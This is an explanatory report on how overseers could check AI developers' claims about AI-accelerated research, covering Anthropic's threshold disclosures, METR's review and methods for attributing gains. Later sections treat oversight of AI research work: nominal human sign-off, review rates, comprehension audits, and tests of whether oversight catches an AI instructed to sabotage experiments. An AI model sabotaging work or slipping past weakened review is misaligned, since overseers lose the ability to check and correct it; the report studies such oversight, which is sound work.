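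*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was still fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it now called its own models a "key factor" in sustaining the faster trend. Both claims can be true, because a breakthrough or a larger training run can start a faster trend that AI help then sustains. A developer that correctly identifies the original cause but never rechecks it could therefore end up with the wrong attribution.

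METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

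At 1.97 times the old pace, a year brings about eleven days less progress than a doubling would. "Less than a factor of 2" would also be true of a 1.2-times speedup, and readers of the public report had little reason to assume the higher number. Greenblatt, who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards no crossing by that date. METR therefore showed that Anthropic's public wording hid how close the call was, but not that its denial was false.

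Trade secrecy, McCandlish's reason for the redactions, doesn't explain the vaguer wording well, because "roughly two" doesn't reveal any method. A better innocent explanation is that Anthropic thought its estimate was probably a little high and rounded down. Anthropic also gave METR the private report, which is how the difference was discovered. A company trying to mislead its reviewer would be very unlikely to do that, though the public had only the vaguer version until November.

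### September: a lower bound and a call to slow down

In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With a lower bound of 1.5, the true figure could be 1.6 or 3, so the estimate can't establish that a developer is below 2. An overseer would need an upper bound and, by the reasoning in Milgrom's disclosure model, should become more suspicious if the developer doesn't offer one.

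On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Brinsa writes that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Rodriguez reports that, by the company's own figures, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work end to end early in the year and about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

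Someone can consistently believe that AI has sped up research by 1.5 times and want to slow down. Amodei may have been more worried about the next year than about the last one. But as chief executive he helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which also covers expected acceleration. An overseer who read the card and the essay together should have asked him what pace he expected. A confident forecast of a doubling would have met the pace part of the test even if the latest benchmark scores had not.

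### METR's estimate and the objections to it

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It compared progress since October 2025 with a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, Infobae reports. This range is wider than the interval for benchmark scores alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that members of the METR team disagreed among themselves.

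The most useful benchmark evidence came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. thezvi writes that, with public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos had caused a single jump and that the rate of improvement was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that harder to believe because they continued the faster rate of improvement.

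METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of total progress. If progress is twice the baseline rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the baseline. AI therefore multiplied progress by about 1.7 and produced 40% of the year's total. Anthropic would comply with a rule that limits the AI-attributable multiple to 2. The same facts could cross Anthropic's own threshold, because total progress has doubled and AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase. A statute that uses "80%" without saying what it is a percentage of would probably lead to years of litigation.

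These figures are uncertain because the pace is uncertain. If AI supplied 80% of the increase throughout METR's range, its share of total progress would be 18% at the low end and 53% at the high end.

The public can see only some of METR's reasons for crediting AI, because METR agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. The public evidence includes researchers' accounts of faster work, early signs of models doing research on their own, and timing. Rodriguez points out that the speed-up began around October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which weakens the timing evidence. The case for crediting AI depends more on how long the speed-up lasted. As Rodriguez describes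 METR's reasoning, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but can't explain why it went on for so long.

Staff estimates are even less useful. In October, users of the best internal model reported twelvefold productivity, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's formula, that would mean almost four times the overall pace, above the top of METR's range. Either the formula gives researchers too much weight or the employees greatly overestimated their productivity.

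The philosopher Toby Ord made what Rodriguez considers the strongest objection. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. But outsiders can't see that evidence, so they can't use it to judge whether Ord is right without trusting METR.

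Anthropic's progress also looks less impressive when compared with the whole industry than with its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he was convinced.

Industry-wide totals can also overstate acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at revenue, which benchmark tuning can't inflate directly. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic's share rises, the total grows faster even if neither company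 does. A rule that measured progress across the whole industry would have the same problem.

METR gives other reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a doubling easier to reach. The estimate could also be too low if further automation speeds up research again. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

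The report changed some informed observers' views. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on tests of public models, that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

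### November: three versions of one paragraph

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR finished its work, and Zinner compares how the company described its threshold in three successive filings. On October 26 it warned that it might recognise a large speed-up in its own work only afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and deleted a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

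The determination relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it has observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner rightly says that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about how fast the company improves its models. A developer that reports only model by model could truthfully say each time that the model had not met the threshold, even while its overall pace doubled.

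Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the admission any better than they could check the interviews behind April's denial. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things the redactions kept it from discussing. Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. On November 5 McCandlish had promised a company report on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. Zinner, writing a week later, found no separate announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

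An admission against a company's own interest is normally more credible, but it's unclear whether this one was against Anthropic's interest. Crossing the threshold has fairly mild consequences under its policy, and Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". The filing offered shares at $70 to $78, and Observer reports that the top of that range would value the company at about $1.02 trillion. Investors might welcome evidence of faster progress. US securities law also makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in a registration statement, while no comparable rule specifically covers system cards. Investor interest or legal liability could explain why the determination appeared in the filing first, but nothing in the record shows whether either influenced it.

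If METR's more worrying possibility is right and Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, the determination came almost four months late. At double speed, that delay would cover nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's explanation is that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". This could plausibly cause an honest error, because benchmark scores reflect a faster research process only after it has produced a model.

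Anthropic's published estimates rose throughout the year, from well short of a doubling in April to at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, before it declared that the threshold had been crossed. Repeated upward revisions could suggest deliberate understatement, since honest errors should go both ways, but they could also come from an honest developer whose indicators lagged behind a rising pace. An overseer would need Anthropic's private estimate from each date to tell which. METR has described one for August, which was 0.03 below the threshold, and Anthropic thought its central figure was probably too high. That estimate is grounds for criticising the phrase "less than a factor of 2", but it doesn't show that anyone chose the phrase to deceive.

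## Checking a claim that compute, data or human insight caused the gain

A developer can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose how much of a gain to attribute to each cause. Suppose a new model scores 16 points above its predecessor on a capability index. The developer used more compute than last time and had AI agents help with the research. The table uses invented figures to show the gain with and without each of these.

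| | Without AI help | With AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old compute | 0 | 4 |
| New compute | 6 | 16 |

Compute and AI help together produce 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, since agents with more chips can run more experiments. If the developer credits AI first, AI gets 4 points and compute gets 12. If it credits compute first, compute gets 6 and AI gets 10. The average of the two orders gives AI 7. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide joint profits or costs fairly. If the rule limits AI's contribution to 8 points, the developer complies when it credits AI first or uses the average, but exceeds the limit when it credits compute first, even though all three calculations use accurate numbers.

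By definition, the AI-attributable gain is the total gain minus what the developer would have gained without AI help, which here is 16 minus 6, or 10 points. If the rule leaves out this subtraction, developers may use the average instead because it sounds fairer. The rule should also warn that the gains attributed to each cause won't add up to the total, since by the same reasoning 12 of the 16 points depended on the added compute.

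The unit of measurement also affects how much credit each cause gets. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, as Anthropic's "effective scaleup" does, so doubling both counts as a fourfold scale-up. If the old model had 100 units, the first doubling adds 100 and the second adds 200, so whichever cause is counted second appears twice as important. Measured in multiples, each contributes a factor of two in either order. A limit stated in multiples therefore avoids this order effect, but it doesn't remove true interaction, such as agents that become useful only once there are enough chips to run them.

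### Compute

An overseer can start by checking metered compute use. A developer that credits compute should be able to show how many chip-hours it used for the main training run, reinforcement learning, experiments and running research agents. The overseer can compare those figures with invoices, electricity bills and cluster logs. This probably takes analysts days or weeks if the records exist. METR got much of this information at Anthropic, where thezvi reports that it saw training compute in each domain, improvements in compute utilisation, and spending on AI agents over time.

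Compute can explain an unusually large gain only if it grew unusually fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. If a developer's compute quadrupled both last year and this year, that growth helps explain its progress in both years but can't explain why progress was faster this year.

Usage meters don't record why compute use went up. Suppose a developer reports that its compute use tripled. It had twice as many chips, and each was busy for 1.5 times as many hours because AI agents fixed crashes and queued jobs overnight. On a log scale, AI help accounts for 37% of the increase. The overseer should ask for chip counts and utilisation separately, and ask why utilisation rose.

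The more direct test is to rerun the new training recipe at the old scale. If the old amount of compute still yields 14 of the 16 points, compute contributed little and the claim fails. But in the first example this rerun yields 4 points, which makes compute look responsible for 12. Measuring the gain attributable to AI takes a different rerun, which keeps the new compute and leaves out everything AI contributed. If compute grew 4.1-fold, the first rerun costs about 24% as much as the original run with the new recipe, while the second costs as much as that original run. Few developers would volunteer for the second, and who should pay for it depends on who has the burden of proof.

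Developers can save money by running ablations on small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and let capability equal T times the smaller of A and T. Suppose AI agents raise A from 2 to 10. In a small test with T = 2, capability is 4 both before and after, so the agents seem to have contributed nothing. At T = 10, the same improvement raises capability from 20 to 100.

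*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers extrapolated evidence that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and the benefit of both depends on scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers. The other, known as Chinchilla scaling, rebalanced training towards more data and smaller networks. The exact size of these effects is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which is hard to measure. Small tests can understate the contribution of innovations like these, but they can also overstate a contribution, since a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. An overseer that can't get a full-size rerun should at least ask for ablations at several sizes and check whether the contribution grows or shrinks with scale.

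Even a perfect ablation measures only how much a component improves the model, while the limit concerns whether the developer would have had that component in time without AI. If AI wrote a component, staff might have written the same code a month later. Or AI agents might have run the experiments that led a person to a good idea, leaving no AI-made component to remove.

### How much usually comes from compute

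A developer that can't afford reruns may fall back on published estimates of how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. The ranges of these estimates are too wide to decide a close case. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress, so they count any capability growth that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic. That remainder includes human ideas, better data, AI help and any error in the compute figure, so this method can't separate AI's contribution from a person's.

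*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the method to METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper divides the horizon's growth rate by its sensitivity to compute, then subtracts the growth rate of compute. By this estimate, algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year (1.265 log points), with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37 times (0.667 to 3.614). The sensitivity estimate comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and the paper advises caution in applying it to others.

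The next table combines these figures with the 4.1-fold growth in compute, but only roughly, because the two estimates cover different sets of models. The last column shows how much faster algorithms would have to improve to double total progress if compute kept growing at its usual rate.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute's share of progress | Speed-up in algorithms needed to double total progress |
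| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9× (low end) | 68% | 4.1× |
| 3.5× (central) | 53% | 3.1× |
| 37× (high end) | 28% | 2.4× |

At the low end of the range, compute would account for 10.9 points of the 16-point gain and everything else for 5.1. A developer could then say it was under the 8-point limit even if AI had done all the rest. At the high end, 11.5 points would remain. An industry average also can't establish what happened at one company, so an overseer should use it only to check whether a claim is plausible.

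*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress directly in two ways, and a developer may prefer one of them. The first looks for later models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute, and the second looks for later models that do better on the same compute budget. If new algorithms mostly help at large scale, the first approach will tend to understate their value, because it looks at models that used less compute. Both approaches require knowing how much compute a model used, which developers often keep secret.

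The timing of a gain rarely identifies its cause either. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though one measure it examined showed no acceleration. But developers also began scaling inference compute and using more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so a company could credit any of these changes and the dates would fit.

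### New data

To check a claim that data caused the gain, the overseer should ask who or what generated and filtered the data and graded the model's answers. Synthetic data is AI output, and Hyperdimensional counts producing it among the tasks that make up much of AI research.

Suppose staff write 500 programming exercises, a model turns them into 10,000 variations, a second model keeps 4,000, and a third grades attempts to solve them. The developer can truthfully say that every exercise derives from one that a person wrote. But AI chose which exercises to keep and wrote at least 3,500 of the 4,000.

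Checking the origin of data is fairly easy. The overseer draws a random sample, weighted by how heavily training used each dataset, and traces every item to a contract, a named author or an inference log. If all 300 items in a sample are human work, the overseer can be 95% confident that AI made no more than about 1% of the data, weighted the same way. The overseer can also compare the amount of data with the amount of inference compute used, since generating billions of words with a model takes compute.

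The sample can mislead when the developer doesn't know where the data came from. Contractors paid to write exercises may paste in a chatbot's answers, and the developer would then report the data as human-written in good faith. Text scraped from the web may also come from someone else's AI. That probably shouldn't count as AI help with the developer's research, but the rule should be written to make this clear.

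Knowing where the data came from doesn't show how much it contributed, so the developer also has to train without it. Repeating only the later stage of training, where most such exercises are used, usually costs less than repeating the whole run. But dropping 3,500 AI-written exercises also makes the dataset smaller, so a fair comparison would replace them with human-written ones. At a hypothetical $100 each, the replacements would cost $350,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. The time needed to write them matters more. The gain is AI-attributable if people would have needed another year, but not if they could have finished within the reporting period, in which case AI saved the developer money.

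### Human insight

Ideas leave fewer traces than chips or data. An overseer can look for the earliest message, note or piece of code that describes the idea, then list the AI suggestions and experiments that came before it. The overseer should also find the date of the first result showing that the idea worked.

The date an idea was first recorded and the date the gain would have arrived without AI can point to different causes. For example, a researcher might propose a training trick in March 2025 and shelve it because testing it would take six weeks. In May 2026, agents test forty versions in three days and one succeeds. The idea came from a person and predates the agents, but the gain would not have arrived in that period without them, so it is AI-attributable. Conversely, a model may suggest something before anyone at the company writes it down, but if the suggestion came from a well-known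 paper, staff may have been about to try it anyway.

Anthropic relied on interviews when it credited the gains in Mythos Preview to causes other than AI. Interviews can fill gaps in the logs if the overseer talks to contributors separately and doesn't hint at the convenient answer. For example, the overseer could ask "What were you doing the week before this worked?" instead of the leading question "Did AI play a decisive role?" In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, so a developer could honestly report either the speedup or the smaller gain in value.

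Asking people the same question about several dates helps, because a constant bias distorts the trend less than the level. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

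Interviewing fifteen people might take two investigators a few weeks, which costs little compared with a training run. Interviews can reveal only what staff are allowed to discuss. According to thezvi, METR's interviews at Anthropic followed a scope agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and the technique that produced a gain is likely to be among the company's most sensitive topics. METR also saw data crediting progress to specific staff. An overseer could use such data to choose whom to interview, and then check their AI use around the dates of the main results if the company kept the logs.

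People may also have a clearer memory of the meeting where they had the idea than of the forty failed experiments before it, even if they have no wish to please the company.

Simple arithmetic can help check large claims. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if total progress doubles without faster growth in compute, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people, so she estimates that research labour must increase 4 to 9 times. Kwa's estimate, using Greenblatt's simpler formula, is only about 3.5 times. Either way, a developer that credits a doubling to human insight has to explain how roughly the same people started and kept doing several times as much work.

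People may also deserve much of the credit, but that doesn't lower the AI-attributable gain. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish read METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Hyperdimensional says people at Anthropic probably still specify most of the tasks AI does so well. Both may be right, but if people choose every experiment and AI lets them run twice as many, the results of the extra experiments still depended on AI.

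Experiments can replace some of this guesswork, but the obvious design, giving some researchers AI tools and others none, has become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers were declining to join such a study because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

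A newer pilot avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. An overseer could ask a developer to run the same experiment with its current internal model and the best model from its baseline year, which would take a few dozen working days of skilled staff time. The experiment would measure the newer model's benefit over the older one on a single well-defined task, so it would miss whatever the older model already contributed and provide little evidence about choosing research directions.

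### Demand growth at a coal plant

US air-pollution regulators have spent years on a similar question. Under New Source Review, a Clean Air Act programme, the operator of a power plant must project before a major overhaul whether the plant's emissions will rise afterwards. An increase of 40 tons a year of sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides counts as significant and requires a permit. The operator may leave out emissions that the plant could already have produced in the baseline period and that are unrelated to the overhaul. Emissions from growing demand for electricity can qualify. The exclusion is sensible, because a plant that burns more coal in a hot summer hasn't necessarily changed.

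In 2010 DTE Energy overhauled Unit 2 of its coal plant in Monroe, Michigan, which took 83 days and cost $65 million, according to Justia's *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013). DTE projected that emissions would rise by 3,701 tons of sulphur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, roughly 100 times the level that triggers a permit requirement. It then attributed all 7,797 tons to demand growth, which reduced the counted increase to zero. The state regulator took no action, and DTE started work without a permit.

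The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued DTE and at first lost, because the judge thought the agency had to wait until emissions actually rose. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. According to the National Law Review, the lower court's ruling had protected operators until later data proved their projections wrong. But the appeals court also wrote that operators could start projects without the EPA second-guessing their projections. Schoonover (2015), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, called the decision flawed and read it as allowing the EPA to challenge a projection on narrow procedural grounds but not on its substance.

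The lower court read it much the same way and ruled for DTE again. According to Hunton's *Industry Notches Another New Source Review Victory*, the EPA argued that DTE had excluded too much, but the judge held that the agency could carry out only a "surface review". Under a similar limit, an overseer could check that an AI developer had reported a figure for compute but not whether the figure was right.

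The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision a second time in *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), where Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey found no support for the zero. DTE had cited its "business and engineering judgment" but supplied no documents. When the EPA reran DTE's computer model, the model predicted that demand would fall, and it did after the overhaul.

Daughtrey then applied the two conditions. Unit 2 already ran whenever it could, but breakdowns kept it out of service almost 20% of the time. The overhaul was supposed to fix that and add at least 12 running days a year. DTE therefore couldn't show that the old unit could have produced the extra emissions, or that those emissions were unrelated to the overhaul.

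A computing cluster can be in the same position as Unit 2. If AI agents keep the chips running overnight, when they used to sit idle, metered compute rises, and the developer can describe the whole increase as added compute. Under the power-plant test, the developer would have to show that the old arrangement could have produced the gain and that the gain was unrelated to AI help. In the 16-point example, the new chips could have produced 6 points with the old methods. The developer could exclude those 6, and the other 10 would count against the limit.

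The precedent is weaker than Daughtrey's opinion suggests. A second judge agreed only with the result, and the third dissented, warning that this kind of enforcement would amount to prior approval. Jaffe (2017), a lawyer critical of the ruling, was surprised that the government had won when only one judge supported its reasoning. He pointed out that emissions had not significantly increased after the overhaul. Falling demand may be part of the reason, much as a chip shortage can hide an AI-attributable gain. All three judges accepted that, given the 2013 ruling, later emissions could not excuse a projection that broke the rules when DTE made it.

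The court sent the case back for more proceedings seven years after the overhaul, without finding that DTE had violated the law. By then DTE had installed the missing pollution controls, but the Sixth Circuit said the company could still face penalties and have to make up for emissions during the delay. Daughtrey's opinion establishes that DTE hadn't supported its demand-growth claim, but not whether DTE believed it. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. Earthjustice, which represented the Sierra Club against DTE and so isn't a neutral source, says in *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review of DTE Energy Air Pollution Case* that the EPA, under new leadership, adopted DTE's rejected arguments, and a causal test has little effect if the agency stops enforcing it.

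### Relabelled research in China

The power-plant case concerns one company. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured the relabelling of causes or costs across many firms. China gave firms a large tax cut if their research spending exceeded a percentage of sales that depended on the firm's size. The study used a major tax reform in 2008 to examine how firms responded (summarised in Chen and colleagues, 2017).

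Reported research rose significantly, but some of the increase was ordinary administrative spending under a new name. Using tax records and a model of firms' choices, the economists estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of all reported research, which means firms reported about 32% more research than they did. Co-author Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato told the Duke Chronicle that firms were "gaming the system a little bit". The study also estimated that doubling real research would raise productivity by 9%.

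The Chinese firms wanted to get over a threshold, while a developer near an attribution limit wants to stay under one, but the amounts are comparable. A developer with 10 AI-attributable points and a limit of 8 has to relabel only 20% of them. The study can't show how often AI companies would do this, and an average across firms can't establish that any particular one did. There are too few leading developers for an overseer to repeat the statistical analysis, but it could follow one company's categories over time and ask questions when, for example, "human research" rises just as spending on research agents falls and the total stays the same.

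Relabelling also distorts later measurements. According to VoxEU, researchers must account for misreporting to measure the real returns to research. Suppose a developer's staff produce a gain of 10 points a year without AI. In the first year AI adds 4 points, which the developer credits to human insight, so the human baseline becomes 14. In the second year the model gains 20 points. AI contributed 10 of them, but the false baseline reduces the measured contribution to 6, so the developer appears to stay under a limit of 8 without relabelling anything that year.

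## Checking whether human approval was real

A developer can also record AI work as human work by having a person approve it. Suppose an AI agent tests 200 ways of ordering the training data, recommends one and writes the code for it. A researcher clicks "approve", and the next model gains 5 points. The log has an employee's name on the change, and the developer may list it under human insight. But the gain depended on the agent, so all 5 points are AI-attributable.

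If the researcher had spent two days checking the recommendation and had rejected three bad ones first, the result would have been more reliable but no less dependent on the agent. Even careful approval is at most weak evidence that staff would have found the improvement themselves, since someone who understands a change thoroughly is more likely to have been able to come up with it.

Approval matters much more under rules that classify work by who took part in it. OpenAI's Critical level covers fully automated research, and the scientists who signed a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety wanted no AI system to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Under wording like this, a signature can move a project from forbidden to permitted without changing the work. An overseer then has to find out whether the person who signed exercised any judgement.

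### The line between "leads" and "autonomous"

The scale Anthropic uses to describe its own research has this problem. It comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one.

| Rating | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as lookups and polishing | Work much as they did before |
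| 2 | Assists with parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve outputs |
| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic applied the scale to its own Slack messages and other work records and rated 26% of its AI research at level 4 in August 2026, over 90% at level 3 or above, and none at level 5.

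*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can approve an output at level 4 without understanding it. The definition covers both a researcher who reruns the key experiment and one who approves the output after reading a two-line summary. The second case arguably involves "little" human involvement and belongs at level 5, but a work record usually contains the approval and not the thought behind it, so a rater will probably choose level 4. Anthropic's zero at level 5 may well be correct, but it can't establish that people understood the work at level 4.

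There is some evidence that the human researchers did more than click "approve". The Indian Express reports that METR found human researchers remained in control at Anthropic, and that much of the speed-up came from their using AI as a research assistant. But a researcher can control the direction of a project without understanding much of its code.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A formal approval can lack either one. A tired engineer may approve code she can't follow. Another may understand the code but approve it because the training run starts in an hour and nobody would listen to an objection. An overseer needs different evidence to check for understanding than to check for control.

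### Signs of nominal sign-off

Approval can become nominal even when staff are neither lazy nor dishonest. Human code review has become the constraint on development at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. When review is the slowest step, the easiest way to speed up is to review less. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

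Time per review is the easiest sign to check. Suppose a researcher approves 60 changes in an eight-hour day, and the average change is 600 lines long. That leaves eight minutes per change, so she would have to read more than one line per second without breaks, which is too fast for anyone to understand unfamiliar code. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring researchers' oversight time with automated tracking, though they note the privacy problems. Recorded times can overstate or understate how carefully someone reviewed a change. A review window may stay open through lunch, and someone who designed an experiment may need only a minute to confirm that the agent ran it as she asked.

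An overseer can also count how many proposals reviewers refused or changed. If a team approved 300 AI proposals and refused none, its true refusal rate is probably below 1%. The reviewers may have approved proposals without judging them, or another AI may have already filtered out the bad ones. The overseer should look for refusals that had consequences, such as delaying a training run, and check whether the refused proposal was resubmitted to another reviewer a week later. A developer that knows about this measure can easily have staff reject a few trivial proposals each week, so the overseer should also ignore refusals and edits that only concern variable names or formatting.

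The best public data is on review comments per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024, before AI coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Human reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 they left 1.8 on changes with no detectable AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some of the changes with no detectable use must also have involved AI.

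Part of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are paying half as much attention or less. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change with no detected AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1, or roughly a quarter. The total number of comments rose because there were so many more changes. Reviewers seem to be working harder than before but covering each line less thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues call the falling rate "suggestive" of reduced attention, which seems about right.

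They found a less ambiguous sign in 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. In early 2024, someone other than the author reviewed about half of these accounts' changes, but by June 2026 the share was only 20%. In projects active throughout the study, it fell less, to around 40%. For ordinary accounts, the review rate was typically 8 points lower for changes with detected AI use than for other changes, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights projects by their number of contributors. A high-volume account may not belong to an AI, and open-source projects work differently from a company like OpenAI, so an overseer can't infer from these figures what happens inside a leading developer. But they do give an overseer reason to ask for review rates broken down by account, because a company-wide average can hide a few accounts whose work hardly anyone reads.

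The figures companies already publish are less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people intervene in an agent's work, but an intervention might be someone pointing out a flaw in the method or just typing "that failed, try again".

An overseer could get better evidence by planting mistakes. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how often a company's oversight systems catch an AI instructed to sabotage experiments, and an overseer could test human reviewers in a similar way on a smaller scale. If the overseer adds 20 flawed proposals to the normal queue and reviewers approve 18, their approval of the other proposals means very little. The developer would need a way to withdraw the flawed changes before they did damage, and staff would have to know that such tests happen, or they will reasonably feel tricked. Chan and colleagues also propose comparing defect rates in finished AI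 work at different levels of oversight. If changes that people reviewed contain as many defects as changes nobody looked at, the reviews probably weren't adding much.

### Comprehension audits

Another sign of real approval is that the reviewer can explain the choice without help. Bodkin and colleagues have turned this into a procedure called a comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence. Auditors pick a contribution, such as a change to the training recipe or a completed experiment, and question the people responsible for it. Those people may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

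The auditors study the code, results and decision records before telling anyone they have chosen the contribution. They then hold the meeting at short notice, for up to, say, ninety minutes. Contributors must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.

The depth of understanding that the auditors expect depends on the subject:

- Contributors need deep understanding of the design, of how the software behaves, and of the process that led to it, including why they made each major change.
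- They need good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results.
- They need only limited understanding of why the model itself behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

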